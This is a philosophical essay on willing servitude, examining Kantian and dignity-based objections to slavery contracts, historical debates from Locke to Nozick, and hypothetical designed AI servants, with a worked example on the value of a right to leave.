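# Willing Servitude: Kantian and Dignity-Based Objections, and Whether a Fully Rational Agent Could Consent to Being Unfree

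## Willing servitude and the Kantian ideas used to judge it

Willing servitude is the condition of someone who serves another under that other's direction and wants to do so. In moral and political philosophy, it tests any theory that gives great weight to consent. If a competent adult may agree to surgery, a boxing match or a badly paid job, it is not obvious why the same adult may not agree to become a permanent servant. Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), and others who start from the idea of human dignity, think that something can be wrong with servitude even when the servant has no complaint, but they disagree about what it is. Some recent versions of the problem concern hypothetical artificial minds designed to enjoy serving.

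In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) presents the hard case of a servant that is an artificial mind, roughly as intelligent as a human, with moral status, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. It wants to be a servant and has no contrary desire. The work makes it happy and never requires it to do anything immoral. It could leave at any time but won't, because it wants to stay. The familiar objections to slavery, which concern violence, confinement and thwarted plans, therefore don't apply. Bales believes there are strong moral reasons against creating such a servant, but he concedes that neither ownership nor force is the central problem, since the servant would keep serving without either.

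A willing servant won't complain, and the person served has no reason to. A Kantian critic therefore has to find a wrong that does not depend on anyone feeling wronged.

### What counts as servitude

Servitude here means a standing condition of acting for another's ends under their direction. Four features distinguish it from similar conditions.

| | Does someone own the person? | Who directs the work? | May the person leave? | Whose ends does the work serve? |
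|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery | Yes | The owner | No | The owner's |
| Servitude without ownership | No | The one served | Sometimes | Those of the one served |
| Employment | No | The employer, within agreed limits | Yes | The employer's, and the worker's own through pay |
| Voluntary devotion | No | Mostly the devoted person | Yes | Another's, which the devoted person has taken up |

Slavery is the kind of servitude in which one person holds powers of ownership over another. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, instead holds that slavery requires someone to force the slave to work against the slave's will. On that definition, a willing slave is a contradiction in terms, so the definition alone settles whether one could consent to slavery. Defining slavery by ownership leaves that question open, because a person could belong to someone else and be glad of it.

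Petersen also sets aside a case of voluntary devotion that he thinks needs no argument. The members of a "Robot Volunteer Corps" direct themselves, and they choose to serve humans from among many ends they could have pursued, as some people devote themselves to the good of whales.

*A Kantian Defense of Self-Ownership* (Taylor 2004) ranks the ways to get another person's help: finding a partner who shares the aim, appealing to a volunteer's sympathy, hiring an employee honestly, hiring one by fraud, threatening force and using it. Most people would object to the methods near the bottom of this ranking. The willing servant belongs at the top, with the partner and the volunteer, because she shares the aim completely. So if her servitude is wrong, the fault must lie in the ongoing condition of servitude itself or in how she came to want it.

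Willingness also has to mean more than not objecting. Bales excludes anyone who serves to earn a wage or avoid punishment, so a willing servant wants to serve for its own sake. This desire can take two forms. One servant wants to do whatever the master wants, and cleans the room because the master would like it clean. Another loves cleaning rooms, and the master happens to benefit. Bales applies one of his objections, that a servant's desires have no independent life, only to the first kind of servant. That seems right, because someone who loves cleaning for its own sake may lead a narrow life, but loving it does not subordinate her to anybody.

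### Two routes to wanting it

A person who already has a life, with plans and attachments, may choose to serve. A maker may also create a mind that wants to serve from the start, and such a mind is a designed servant.

Neither route includes hypnotising or rewiring an existing person into servility, which Petersen calls uncontroversially wrong. Bales uses a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele to support theories on which autonomy depends on how people got their desires as well as on what those desires are. Ann is an industrious graduate student. Beth is not, though she is thriving in her own way. Then the dean hypnotises Beth into a psychological twin of Ann in the relevant respects. It is natural to judge that Ann governs her own life and that the dean has badly damaged Beth's ability to govern hers. A defender of designed servants can accept all of this and reply that a designed servant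 resembles Beth only in part, since it had no earlier self to override.

Three cases recur below. The first is a person who signs a slavery contract, permanently giving herself to an owner. The second is the deferential wife, an example Bales takes from a 1973 essay by Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and lives to serve him. The third is Petersen's laundry robot, designed to find the look and smell of clean clothes so rewarding that it arrives at the house wanting to do laundry.

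The signer chooses servitude, while the robot is designed for it. The wife also seems to choose it, but Bales thinks it plausible that her desires grew out of internalised oppression, so how she came to be servile is less clear than in the signer's case.

An argument against one of these cases can fail to apply to another. If a contract of slavery is void, the signer is not bound by hers, but this makes no difference to the robot, which never signed anything and had no earlier freedom to give away. An argument from loss has the same limitation. We can compare the signer's life in servitude with the life she would otherwise have led, whereas a designed servant would probably never have existed otherwise. Other arguments apply only to the designed servant. Bales objects that its maker marks a mind out as subservient from the start, which nobody need have done to the signer. Only an objection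 to the condition of servitude itself could apply to every case, and it could not depend on how any particular servant came to be in that condition.

### Humanity, price and dignity

Much of the vocabulary for such objections comes from Kant. Scholars cite him by the volume and page of the standard German edition, so 4:428 means volume 4, page 428.

Kant derives his Formula of Humanity in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), at 4:428–429. The things people want, he argues, have worth only because somebody wants them. If all worth were conditional in this way, no moral law could command everyone regardless of their wishes. So if there is such a law, something must have absolute worth. Kant proposes that rational nature, the capacity to set ends and act for reasons, has this worth. Each of us, he thinks, necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself, and every other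 rational being does so on the same rational ground. He presents this last claim as a postulate, to be supported later in the book. The formula commands us to treat humanity, in oneself and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". "Humanity" here means rational nature rather than the human species, so the formula covers every possible rational being.

The word "merely" matters because people use one another as means all the time. In Petersen's example, a shopkeeper serves a customer's ends while the customer respects the shopkeeper's. Kant's example of misuse is a lying promise, whose victim could not possibly share the deceiver's end. The willing servant does well by that test because she shares her master's end more fully than most employees share their employer's.

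But the formula also covers one's own person, and Kant's example is suicide. Someone who kills himself to escape a burdensome condition uses a person as a mere means to keeping life bearable until it ends, and Kant concludes that I may not "dispose of the human being in my own person". He finds a misuse here even though the person fully consents, so anyone who wants to condemn willing servitude in Kant's terms will rely on this half of the formula. Extending the point from suicide to servitude needs a separate argument, however, because a servant goes on living, thinking and setting ends, even if all of them are ends of service.

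A few pages later, at 4:434–435, Kant separates price from dignity. A thing has a price if something else can replace it as an equivalent. Skill and diligence in labour, such as a cook's, have a market price. Wit and a lively imagination have an affective price, because people enjoy them without needing them. Dignity belongs to what has no equivalent, which for Kant means morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, so the cook herself has no price.

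For Kant, dignity depends on the capacity to judge by moral principles. A servant who never questions an order still has this capacity, so she still has dignity, and no amount of comfort would be a fair exchange for it. But she may not have exchanged it, since a lifetime of cooking for someone might involve giving only her skill, which has a market price.

Taylor quotes a more relevant sentence from Kant's later *Metaphysics of Morals*: a human being can be "his own master but cannot be the owner of himself", because he is accountable to the humanity in his own person. An owner may dispose of a thing as he pleases, but on Kant's view nobody may dispose of himself that way. Taylor lists voluntary servitude, along with suicide, the sale of organs and prostitution, among the acts Kant rejects for this reason.

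### Autonomy, free will and external freedom

"Autonomy" is probably the most misleading word in the debate. For Kant it means the will's property of being a law to itself (4:440). Heteronomy, the opposite, arises when the will takes its rule from some object it wants (4:441). A person who refuses to lie because he wants to keep his good name follows a heteronomous principle, while one who would refuse even if lying brought no disgrace follows an autonomous one.

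A person can take orders and still be autonomous in Kant's sense. At 4:434 Kant connects dignity with obeying only those laws that one also gives oneself, and by laws he means moral laws. A servant who keeps her word to her employer because promises ought to be kept acts autonomously, while a rich man who merely follows his whims does not. A willing servant who serves because she loves serving acts heteronomously, from inclination, but so does anyone who makes a cup of tea because he wants one, so heteronomy cannot be what distinguishes servitude.

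Bales instead uses "autonomy" to mean personal autonomy, which varies from person to person. An autonomous person in this sense is appropriately self-governing, with actions and desires that nobody else has imposed. The deferential wife may have too little of this autonomy even if she keeps her promises on principle.

Kant ties free will to moral autonomy. He describes the will as a kind of causality that rational beings have, which is free when it can act independently of alien causes (4:446), and he concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same" (4:447). He adds that a rational being can act only under the idea of its own freedom (4:448). No one can give up this freedom by contract, and a slave has it as fully as the owner does.

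External freedom, by contrast, is a relation between people. In *The Science of Right*, an English version of the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant defines it at 6:237–238 as independence of another's compulsory will, so far as that independence can coexist with everyone else's under a universal law. He holds that it is the only right we have by birth, and that it already contains the quality of being one's own master and an innate equality, by which others may bind me to no more than I may bind them to in return. The theory of right covers only outward conduct. If I am indifferent to your freedom, or even wish to infringe it, I do you no wrong of this kind until I act. It therefore seems that a kind owner restricts a slave's external freedom just as much as a cruel one.

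The Kant scholar Uleman was surprised that Kant, so committed to a will outside space and time, also cared about the freedom of bodies to move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* links the two through the value of humanity, because beings who can govern themselves morally and set their own ends are owed room to do so.

*Law and Morality in Kant's Political Theory* (Brecher and Hirsch 2025) distinguishes two meanings of external freedom. It can be a capacity to direct one's choices at things in the world, or a normative relation between persons in which each is independent of the others' choice. A prisoner in a cell has lost much of the capacity, while a slave whose owner lets him roam has kept most of it but lost the independence. On the reading Brecher and Hirsch prefer, the innate right protects us against other people's power to put us under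 obligations, as far as everyone can enjoy the same protection.

If the laundry robot may leave whenever it likes, and nobody has the right to stop it, its external freedom seems intact however single-minded its devotion. The signer has given up her external freedom, though not her free will, even if her owner never gives an order. An argument from external freedom therefore applies to the signer but hardly to a servant who may leave. But Kant also includes "Do not make thyself a mere means for the use of others" among the duties of right at 6:236, and he grounds it in the right of humanity in our own person. So even the part of his theory that ignores motives includes a duty that falls on the would-be servant herself.

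### Three questions about consent

Consent to servitude raises three questions that are easily confused: whether it can bind the person who gives it, whether it can be rational to give, and whether it can make the servitude permissible. The answers can differ. A gambler who borrows at a ruinous rate has made a foolish promise that may still bind him. A destitute woman may have excellent reasons to sign an agreement that no court should enforce. Even if that agreement cannot bind her tomorrow, it might make it permissible to accept her service today, while she still wants to give it.

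Taylor also distinguishes having a right to do something from being at liberty to do it. I might have a right to kill myself, meaning that others must not interfere, and still have an unenforceable duty to myself to go on living. Taylor does not claim that Kant held this view, and notes that Kant called suicide murder. Applied to servitude, the distinction would mean that a woman who signs herself into service could wrong herself by signing, and that a bystander who tore up the contract would also wrong her.

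For a designed servant, permissibility becomes by far the most important question. The servant made no agreement, so there is no question of whether one binds it. Serving suits its aims, so it is rational at least in the thin sense of choosing what best serves one's aims. Permissibility concerns the maker's conduct before there was anyone to ask and, separately, how people should treat the servant once it exists. Bales discusses only the making. He concludes that we have pro tanto reasons against it, meaning reasons with real weight that other reasons can outweigh, and he thinks they will sometimes be strong enough to make it impermissible.

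## Kant's argument that a slavery contract cannot bind

Suppose the signer, who permanently gave herself to an owner, changes her mind after a year. Kant thought she would owe the owner nothing, because a contract of slavery contradicts itself. He makes the point twice in the *Metaphysics of Morals*: at 6:283, while discussing how far the head of a household may use its servants, and at 6:330, while discussing which labour contracts a state should recognise. Taken together, the two passages contain this argument:

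1. Only a person can make a contract or owe anything under one.
2. In a contract of slavery, one party gives up the whole of her freedom for the other's advantage.
3. Whoever does that becomes the other's property, and so ceases to be a person.
4. Once the contract takes effect, then, nobody is left who could owe the service it promises.
5. A contract that removes the person who has to perform it contradicts itself, so it is void.

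Kant's argument does not depend on cruelty, fraud or poverty, so someone who is delighted with the bargain is no more bound by it than someone who signed because she was hungry.

Lu-Adler (2025), in *Slavery and Kant's Doctrine of Right*, traces the conclusion that a slavery contract cannot bind to Kant's lectures of the 1780s and notes that it was common among writers on natural law. She adds that Kant assumes the signer starts out as a citizen with civil personality, meaning the legal standing to make claims on fellow citizens. That assumption matters later, when the enslaved person never had such standing.

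### Rousseau and Locke on selling oneself

Jean-Jacques Rousseau had already attacked self-sale in *The Social Contract* (1762, book I, chapter 4). Like Kant, he called such a contract empty because it contradicts itself, but Lu-Adler notes that he went further than Kant by denying that there is any right of slavery at all. He was responding to the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who had argued that if one man may enslave himself to whomever he pleases, a whole people may hand itself over to a ruler.

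An essay on Oxford University Press's blog attributes three arguments against slavery contracts to Rousseau. First, a slave would have no rights against the master, and an agreement under which one side owes nothing is not a contract. Second, giving up freedom also means giving up moral responsibility, so a slave could have no duty to obey. Third, the right to direct one's own actions is essential to human nature, so no human being can be without it. Kant's argument is closest to the second, since both depend on whether the slave can still owe anything.

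In the *Second Treatise* (1690), John Locke argues instead that a man cannot consent to put himself under someone who may kill him at will, because he has no power over his own life (section 23). Locke's objection is that the seller lacks what he is trying to sell, not that the bargain is contradictory. He accepts a milder bargain in section 24. Once an agreement limits the master's power, he holds, slavery has ceased, and men who sold themselves on such terms sold themselves only into "drudgery".

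Ellerman, in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, calls that word a euphemism. He points out that the English jurist William Blackstone likewise condemned strict slavery as impossible while defending a master's right to someone's perpetual service, which Blackstone compared to a seven-year apprenticeship extended for life. Ellerman is a little hard on Locke, because a servant whom nobody may kill has a protection that a Roman slave lacked, even though she still can't leave.

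### A sale completed at signing

Kant's fourth step assumes that the signer still has something to do after she signs, but some contracts leave one side with nothing more to do. In the OUPblog essay's example, a customer pays a courier in advance to deliver a parcel. The customer then owes the courier nothing, yet they still have a contract. A slaveholder could likewise pay in advance, either to someone the slave names or to the slave, who would have to spend the money before the service began or lose his claim to it.

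The courier example answers Rousseau's complaint that the master would owe nothing. It does not affect Kant's argument, because the courier still has an obligation to deliver the parcel, whereas in Kant's argument the slave, who is supposed to do the work, ceases to be a person who can have obligations.

Kant's own theory of contract supplies a better objection. In the *Science of Right*, sections 20–21, he holds that a contract gives me another person's promise but not yet the thing promised. If I buy a horse and leave it with the seller, I have only a claim against the seller. If I take it straight to my stable, I have a right to it against everyone, and the seller has nothing further to do. A defender of slavery contracts can argue that the signer likewise hands herself over by signing, so it doesn't matter that nobody is left to perform the contract afterwards.

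This does defeat the fourth step as Kant states it, but the contract still cannot turn the signer into a thing that also owes the master obedience. A horse owes its owner nothing, so it breaks no promise by bolting, though he may fetch it back. If the signer has really become like the horse, she does no wrong by running away, and the master merely holds her captive. If he insists that she *ought* to obey, he is treating her as someone who can owe things, which means she never ceased to be a person.

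A completed sale might still give the buyer a right against everyone else, including anyone who shelters the woman who sold herself. That depends on whether she had the right to sell herself, which the contradiction alone does not settle.

### Treated as a thing without becoming one

The third step is the weakest, because signing a contract doesn't remove the signer's capacity to set ends and act for reasons. In the ordinary sense, the signer is as much a person as before.

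The philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that a slave is property, that property is a mere thing, and that a thing cannot be party to a contract. The OUPblog essay replies that only a person can be a slave (a cat can't). Slaves resemble things in one respect, that someone owns them, but this does not make them things. The essay's main example is Guy, who agrees to act as Doll directs and allows her to use force if he falls short. He gives her the *right* to direct his actions but keeps his free will, and he sometimes disobeys on purpose. He can deserve blame for that, which would make no sense if he had become an object.

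So "ceases to be a person" should be read as the loss of legal standing. At 6:241 Kant considers human beings who have duties but no rights, and gives serfs and slaves as examples. Guy seems to fit this description exactly. But as Lu-Adler explains, Kant gives such beings no place in his system of right, which covers only relations between persons who have both rights and duties.

On this reading, a court that enforced the contract would give the signer's word legal effect because she is a person, and from then on refuse to hear her. That is objectionable, but it may not be contradictory. The court could say that she had standing until the contract took effect and then lost it, much as people lose a citizenship by renouncing it. To show that duties without rights are impossible, Kant would have to rely on innate equality, which rules out one-sided obligations. A critic who thinks people can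 waive their rights will ask why she can't waive her innate equality too.

Kant often writes elsewhere that someone who behaves degradingly "throws himself away" and becomes a thing, which others may treat as they please. This complicates his argument against slavery contracts, because if people can become things by behaving badly, they might also be able to do so by contract. Aaron Bunch, in *Throwing Oneself Away* (2014), argues that someone who throws himself away keeps his humanity but has refused, or otherwise failed, to claim the respect that it authorises him to claim.

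If that is also true of the signer, she can start claiming respect again whenever she likes, which is a good reason to think her earlier signature cannot bind her. This gives less reason to object to a master whose servant remains content. On Bunch's reading, someone who does not claim respect leaves others no choice but to treat her as a thing, and they can do so while still respecting her humanity.

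### Service for life

The contradiction does not arise if the signer gives up only the right to leave. She keeps her right to life, to decent food and to a day of rest, and she can sue if her master beats her, so she remains a person in law and in fact. Locke's drudge and Blackstone's perpetual servant are in roughly this position.

Kant recognizes part of the difficulty at 6:330, where he considers a man who agrees to services of no fixed amount in return for wages, board or protection. Kant argues that this man has given himself away as property, even if the parties call him a subject rather than a slave, because a master who may use the man's powers as he pleases may also exhaust them until the man dies or despairs. A valid labour contract must therefore fix the kind and amount of work. At 6:283 Kant also denies that a household may engage a servant for life, and he requires that either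 side be able to give notice.

The limit on amount follows from his argument, since an unlimited claim on someone's powers is in effect ownership of that person. The limit on duration is harder to derive. A gardener might promise to garden forty hours a week until she dies. The work is definite in kind and amount, and nobody may work her to death. She remains a person under this agreement, so if Kant is right that her promise cannot bind her, the reason must be something other than the loss of her personhood.

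### One's own master but not one's own property

A stronger Kantian reply starts from 6:270, where Kant holds that a human being is his own master but not his own owner. I can't sell a house that isn't mine, even if I hand over the keys at once. In the same way, the signer can't make her master an owner by delivering herself on the spot, because she never owned herself and so has no ownership to transfer. This reply answers the case modelled on the horse, which the argument from contradiction could not.

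Kant's argument resembles Locke's but rests on different grounds. Locke thought that people belong to the God who made them. Kant held that a human being is accountable to the humanity in his own person, so his restriction does not depend on a divine owner.

Kant's argument seems to conflict with an essay he wrote a few years earlier, in 1793. There he holds that no legal act can end a man's "proprietary rights in himself" (in the translation Ellerman quotes), which sounds like the self-ownership he later denies. The two statements are compatible if we distinguish a right to exclude others from a power to dispose of oneself. A trustee, for example, may evict trespassers from a house she has no power to sell.

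Taylor finds it harder to keep the two apart. He tries to derive a right of transfer from the right to exclude others. To transfer something to you, I can stop using it, stop excluding you, go on excluding everyone else, and promise to keep this up. He concedes that the derivation gets complicated when the thing transferred is a person, but he doesn't think the problems are insoluble in principle. The derivation therefore depends on the promise being binding, which is the very point in question.

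*Self-Ownership and the Categorical Imperative* (2025) uses a dilemma about the body to argue against deriving self-ownership from Kant. If my body is me or a part of me, owning it means treating a person as an instrument, which the Formula of Humanity forbids. If my body is something external that I possess, interfering with it is like interfering with my other possessions. That isn't in itself using *me* as an instrument, so the formula doesn't support self-ownership.

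The first half of the dilemma assumes that owning something includes permission to ruin it. Taylor's thinner notion of ownership does not include that permission, since his self-owner may have duties to herself that nobody can enforce. But if the signer's duty not to sell herself is of this kind, her sale may be wrong and still valid, as a foolish bequest may be. Kant therefore needs a duty that has legal force to make the contract void.

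### Rightful honour

Kant recognises a duty of right not to make oneself a mere means for others (6:236). He calls this duty rightful honour, after the first of the Roman jurist Ulpian's three precepts of law, to live honourably, which he reads as maintaining one's own worth in relation to others.

In *Kant on Civil Subordination and Duties to Self*, Loriaux argues that voluntary slavery is distinctively wrong because the signer consents to her own "juridical depersonification", which contradicts the right of humanity in her own person. Loriaux holds that honour still allows people to place themselves at someone's service by hiring out their labour or even their person.

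A legal duty to be honourable is strange, because Kant holds that every strict right brings with it an authority to compel, and it is unclear who may compel someone to be honourable. Fining a woman for trying to enslave herself would be perverse. The duty makes better sense as a limit on what other people can acquire from her. A court need not punish her for signing the contract, but it would refuse to return her to a master who claimed her under it.

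The argument from honour also covers more cases than the argument from contradiction. The lifelong gardener remains a person in law, but one could argue that by giving up every means of leaving she has put herself too far at someone else's disposal. However, "mere means" is a much vaguer test than "ceases to be a person". If she loves the garden and wants it to flourish as much as her employer does, she can fairly ask in what sense he is *merely* using her. Kant also criticises people who belittle themselves, but that criticism concerns the vice of servility, not the law of contract.

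### Ellerman and the hired criminal

Ellerman rebuilds the argument on the fact that people can't transfer their decisions to someone else. If I hand you a shovel, you can dig without me, but if I do whatever you tell me, I still decide each time to do it. He traces the idea to the Reformation principle that nobody can believe on another's behalf. The Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson later made it a test for rights, under which a right is inalienable if transferring it to someone else can have no real effect.

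Ellerman's best illustration is the hired criminal. A man hired to help with a burglary would be glad to count as a tool, since tools are not punished, but no contract can make him one. If he knowingly takes part, the law holds him responsible along with the person who hired him. American courts also held slaves responsible for their crimes when it suited them. Ellerman quotes a judge from before the Civil War who regarded slaves as persons when they committed crimes and as things in civil acts.

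A contract of slavery gives someone the legal position of a thing while she remains a responsible person. In his earlier paper, *The Kantian Person/Thing Principle in Political Economy* (1988), Ellerman calls this an institutionalised fraud. Her consent can't cure it, because she remains a responsible person whether or not she consents. This argument is also safer than Kant's, because it relies on the signer being unable to cease to be a person, whereas Kant's third step has her do so.

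Guy's case is still a problem for this argument. The OUPblog essay points out that he never tried to give Doll his power to decide. He gave her a right to direct him and took on a duty to obey, and people can transfer rights and duties. We can imagine a legal system that lets Doll own Guy and still holds him fully responsible for his crimes. Ellerman could object that Guy would still have no legal say in what he is told to do. That would be a serious loss, but it is the loss of a right, and people can lose rights. The impossibility of handing over one's agency explains why slave law was incoherent about crime, but it does not show that a person cannot lose control over her life by agreement.

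### Whether the argument condemns employment

Ellerman thinks the same reasoning makes ordinary employment invalid. In his view, a person has the legal role of a thing if she is not legally responsible for the results of what she does in that role, or if she takes no part in the decisions about it. He thinks employees meet both conditions.

Take the results first. Suppose the people in a firm use up inputs X1 and X2 to make an output Y. Ellerman writes what they have done as a "whole product":

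(Y, −X1, −X2) = (Y, 0, 0) + (0, −X1, −X2)

The first part on the right is the output, and the second is the debt for what went into it. The people who work in the firm, including managers, are in fact responsible for both. But the employer legally owns all the output and owes all the debt, and wages are one of the employer's expenses.

Ellerman asks whom a person acts for when making a decision. A fund manager who invests my money acts for me, so I have delegated the decision, but a borrower who invests money I lent him acts for himself. Ellerman holds that employers are like the borrower, whether the contract runs for a day or a lifetime, so he concludes that people should work for themselves or in firms that the workers govern. The objection doesn't apply to a self-employed plumber, because he controls his own work and bears its costs.

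Ellerman argues that every employee plays two roles, seller of labour and worker, and is a thing only as a worker. This is his reply to the obvious objection that employees don't look much like things, since they sue for unpaid wages and hand in their notice. He notes that when slaveholders hired out slaves to the docks, different people played the two roles, because the owner took the money and the slave did the work.

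The example seems to count against Ellerman. Much of the wrong at the docks was that one person did the work and another held the rights. A free docker does the work and holds the rights himself, and he can go home. The answer depends on whether we ask if someone is a thing in a role or a thing altogether. Kant must have asked about the whole person, since he allowed people to hire themselves out for definite work. Ellerman claims Kant's authority only for the principle itself, and he accepts the conclusion about employment, so Kant's view of hired work is not a problem for him. But anyone who thinks a decent job is compatible with dignity has a reason to reject Ellerman's test.

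### Servants and convicts

Kant's argument against slavery is more modern than the kinds of subordination he allowed. He thought that the head of a household has a special right over his wife, children and domestic servants, which the *Science of Right* defines as possession of someone "as a thing" combined with use of them "as a person". The head cannot transfer this right to anyone else, but he can enforce it. If a wife runs away, Kant allows her husband to bring her back as if she were a thing, and she may do the same to him.

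Kant also classes servants as passive citizens, who lack full civil personality because they depend on someone else for food and protection. Lu-Adler stresses that Kant still regards them as free and equal as human beings, and requires the laws to let anyone work their way up to active citizenship. A servant in Kant's household could therefore be thoroughly subordinate without being a slave, because her work had limits, she could give notice, and she had a chance of becoming an active citizen.

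Kant also accepted slavery as a punishment. According to 6:329–330, a criminal whose life the state spares may lose his civil personality by a court's verdict. He then becomes the property of someone who may use him as a thing. Locke made a similar exception for a man who had forfeited his life by an act that deserved death.

Penal slavery does not directly undo the argument about contracts. A slavery contract makes sense only if the signer remains obligated, whereas a criminal sentence requires nothing from the convict, and the court disposes of him rather than he of himself. But penal slavery does show that Kant thought a living, reasoning human being could lose legal personhood altogether, so he can only mean that nobody can lose it by agreement. It also seems to conflict with his own principles. The convict can still recognise the moral law, so on the account in the *Groundwork* he still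 has dignity, and it is hard to see how anyone could use him as a thing without using him merely as a means. Ellerman's test leaves no obvious room for the exception either, because a convict is as responsible for what he does as anyone else.

### Atlantic slavery

When Kant argued that free people cannot sell themselves into slavery, European states were protecting the ownership of enormous numbers of people who had never consented to being enslaved. Kant knew this, and he used the enslaved Africans of the Caribbean "Sugar Islands" as his example of working a man to death (6:330). Lu-Adler observes that he uses their suffering to warn about labour contracts between citizens, but doesn't say whether their own enslavement was unjust.

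Kant's other remarks on slavery are not much better. The *Metaphysics of Morals* lists enslaved Africans among the goods that came to be used as money. In a lecture of 1792 he called the slave trade morally reprehensible, but added that it would have gone on without the Europeans. In 1795 he described slavery on the Sugar Islands as the cruellest and most calculated kind, but his complaint was that the islands mainly served to train sailors for European wars.

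The Kant scholar Pauline Kleingeld takes a more favourable view, partly because Kant's drafts from this period call the slave trade an offence against the hospitality of black peoples. Lu-Adler replies that the drafts are silent about those already enslaved in the colonies, and that Kant's concern was the effect on Europe. She contrasts him with Louis de Jaucourt, who wrote in the French *Encyclopédie* in 1765 that every human being has a right to freedom everywhere. Jaucourt concluded that the enslaved must go free whatever the law said, even if this destroyed the colonies.

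Lu-Adler accepts that racism may partly explain Kant's silence, but she thinks his theory also contributed to it. Kant holds that people can securely claim their rights only as members of a state. The contradiction he finds in the slavery contract is that a citizen signs away her own citizenship. Africans whom Europeans had bought as goods were not citizens of the states that protected their owners' property, so the argument did not apply to them.

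Lu-Adler offers this as a partial and tentative explanation, and it has to be reconciled with Kant's own statement that the innate right to freedom belongs to everyone by virtue of their humanity. Later Kantians can accept that statement literally. The claim that nobody is property, even their own, and the duty of rightful honour both concern human beings, so neither has to be limited to people within a state's borders. The argument from contradiction has a narrower scope on either reading of Kant, because it voids an agreement and the enslaved people on the Sugar Islands had not made one.

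## When giving up freedom serves an agent's own aims

Some people have chosen to belong to someone else, unlike the enslaved people of the Sugar Islands, who had agreed to nothing. *Voluntary slavery and the meaning of slavery* (2024) collects examples. Under a fourteenth-century body of Scottish law, a free man could give up his liberty in court but could not recover it in his lifetime. In south-western India in the early nineteenth century, some men bound themselves to lifelong service to pay for their weddings. The Victorian sociologist Herbert Spencer reported that East African fugitives in need of protection made themselves slaves by breaking a spear in front of their chosen master.

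A contract of this sort may be void, as Kant thought, and still have been sensible to agree to. If being rational only means serving one's own aims, the claim that no rational agent could consent to being unfree is false if unfreedom would best serve the aims of even one possible agent. Many of the people in the historical cases were choosing between service and destitution, which casts much more doubt on whether they chose freely than on whether they chose rationally.

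### Nozick and Kershnar on selling oneself

The best-known philosophical acceptance of voluntary slavery is two sentences in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where the American libertarian Robert Nozick asks whether a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery and answers that he believes it would. Frederick (2014), in *Voluntary Slavery*, points out that Nozick gives no argument for this answer. *Voluntary enslavement* (2013) compares Nozick's sentences with a passage from Murray Rothbard, a libertarian who disagreed. Rothbard thought that people own themselves inalienably, so nobody can enforce a promise of future obedience. According to Ellerman, in *Inalienable Rights*, the best historical defences of slavery and autocracy also appealed to consent, so Nozick's position is less new than it may look.

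Kershnar (2003), in *A liberal argument for slavery*, argues that people can waive both their right not to be enslaved and their right to withhold a benefit from someone else. If each waiver is valid, making both at once violates no right. He thinks the resulting contract is not clearly exploitative, and liberals presume that adults may make whatever contracts they like, so he concludes that the law ought to permit this one. He concedes that permitting it might have bad consequences, but he thinks a liberal needs more than that to justify a ban.

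He also denies that consent to slavery has to be irrational or involuntary. His example is a criminal who agrees to become a slave if the state, or someone acting for the victim, gives up its claim to punish him harshly. If the criminal would otherwise spend decades in a brutal prison, he may well be right to accept. But his having good reasons to accept does little to show that anyone should make the offer. Someone who hands his wallet to an armed robber also chooses rationally, but the robber still has no right to it.

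The willing servant is a better test, because she values the service itself. Frederick calls someone a natural slave if the most fulfilling life open to them is as another person's slave. He doesn't know whether any natural slaves exist, but he thinks it possible. His "dutiful slave" comes close to the willing servant and takes pride in serving well, like Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. Another of Frederick's types finds making decisions so distressing that he would rather live with worse decisions made by someone else.

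### Twenty years of service

Suppose the signer is planning her next twenty years and scores each year by how well it serves her aims. A contented year of service scores 10, a discontented one −20, and an independent one 6. She would love to serve now, but at the start of each year, including the first, there is a 5% chance that her contentment with service ends for good.

The chance that she is still contented in the first year is 0.95, in the second 0.95², and so on. Her expected number of contented years is the sum of these chances:

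0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95²⁰ ≈ 12.19

That leaves 7.81 years in which she can expect to be discontented if she is still serving. If she can't leave, her twenty years are worth

(12.19 × 10) − (7.81 × 20) ≈ −34

If she can leave, she goes as soon as her contentment ends and lives independently from then on, so they are worth

(12.19 × 10) + (7.81 × 6) ≈ 169

She might also sign up for one year at a time, before knowing how that year will go. She would then be stuck for at most one bad year.

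| | 5% yearly chance of lasting discontent | No chance of discontent |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable service | −34 | 200 |
| Independence | 120 | 120 |
| Service in one-year terms | 152 | 200 |
| Service with a right to leave at any time | 169 | 200 |

With a 5% risk, service is her best choice if she can leave and her worst if she can't. The difference between the two is about 203, so a master who wants an irrevocable bond would have to pay her more than that, in the same units, to make it the better choice. Frederick mentions defences of voluntary slavery in which a parent sells himself to buy food or medical treatment for his family, and a parent might value a child's life at far more than 203. If the master offers only an irrevocable bond, her alternative is independence, and a payment above about 154 is enough.

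If the yearly chance of lasting discontent falls below about 1.4%, irrevocable service ranks above independence even without a payment. The right to leave is still valuable, because each expected year of discontent is worth −20 to her if she has to stay and 6 if she can leave, a difference of 26.

For a designed servant that could never become discontented, the chance is zero. Service is then worth 200 with or without the right to leave, because the servant would never use it. Its maker would need to be very sure about this, since any risk of discontent gives the right some value. But if the maker is correct, then by its own standards the servant loses nothing by being unable to leave.

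If the signer values freedom for its own sake, these sums should include that value in her figure for an independent year. This might raise the figure from 6 to 12, and she would then do better never to serve. If she doesn't value freedom in this way, instrumental reason doesn't require her to. It gives her good grounds for caution about a bond she can't undo, but no general reason against being unfree. Anyone who wants a stronger conclusion has to argue that reason itself requires freedom, whatever the agent's aims.

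### Ulysses and the weak-willed servant

The example assumes that having a right to leave never makes the signer worse off, because she would use it only when leaving served her aims. Real people may use such a right against their own aims. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' enchanting song safely, and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Gerald Dworkin discusses this case in *Paternalism* (1972), an essay on when the law may restrict people for their own good. He thinks the crew may ignore Ulysses's pleas even if Ulysses claims to have changed his mind, because that is the change he wanted to guard against.

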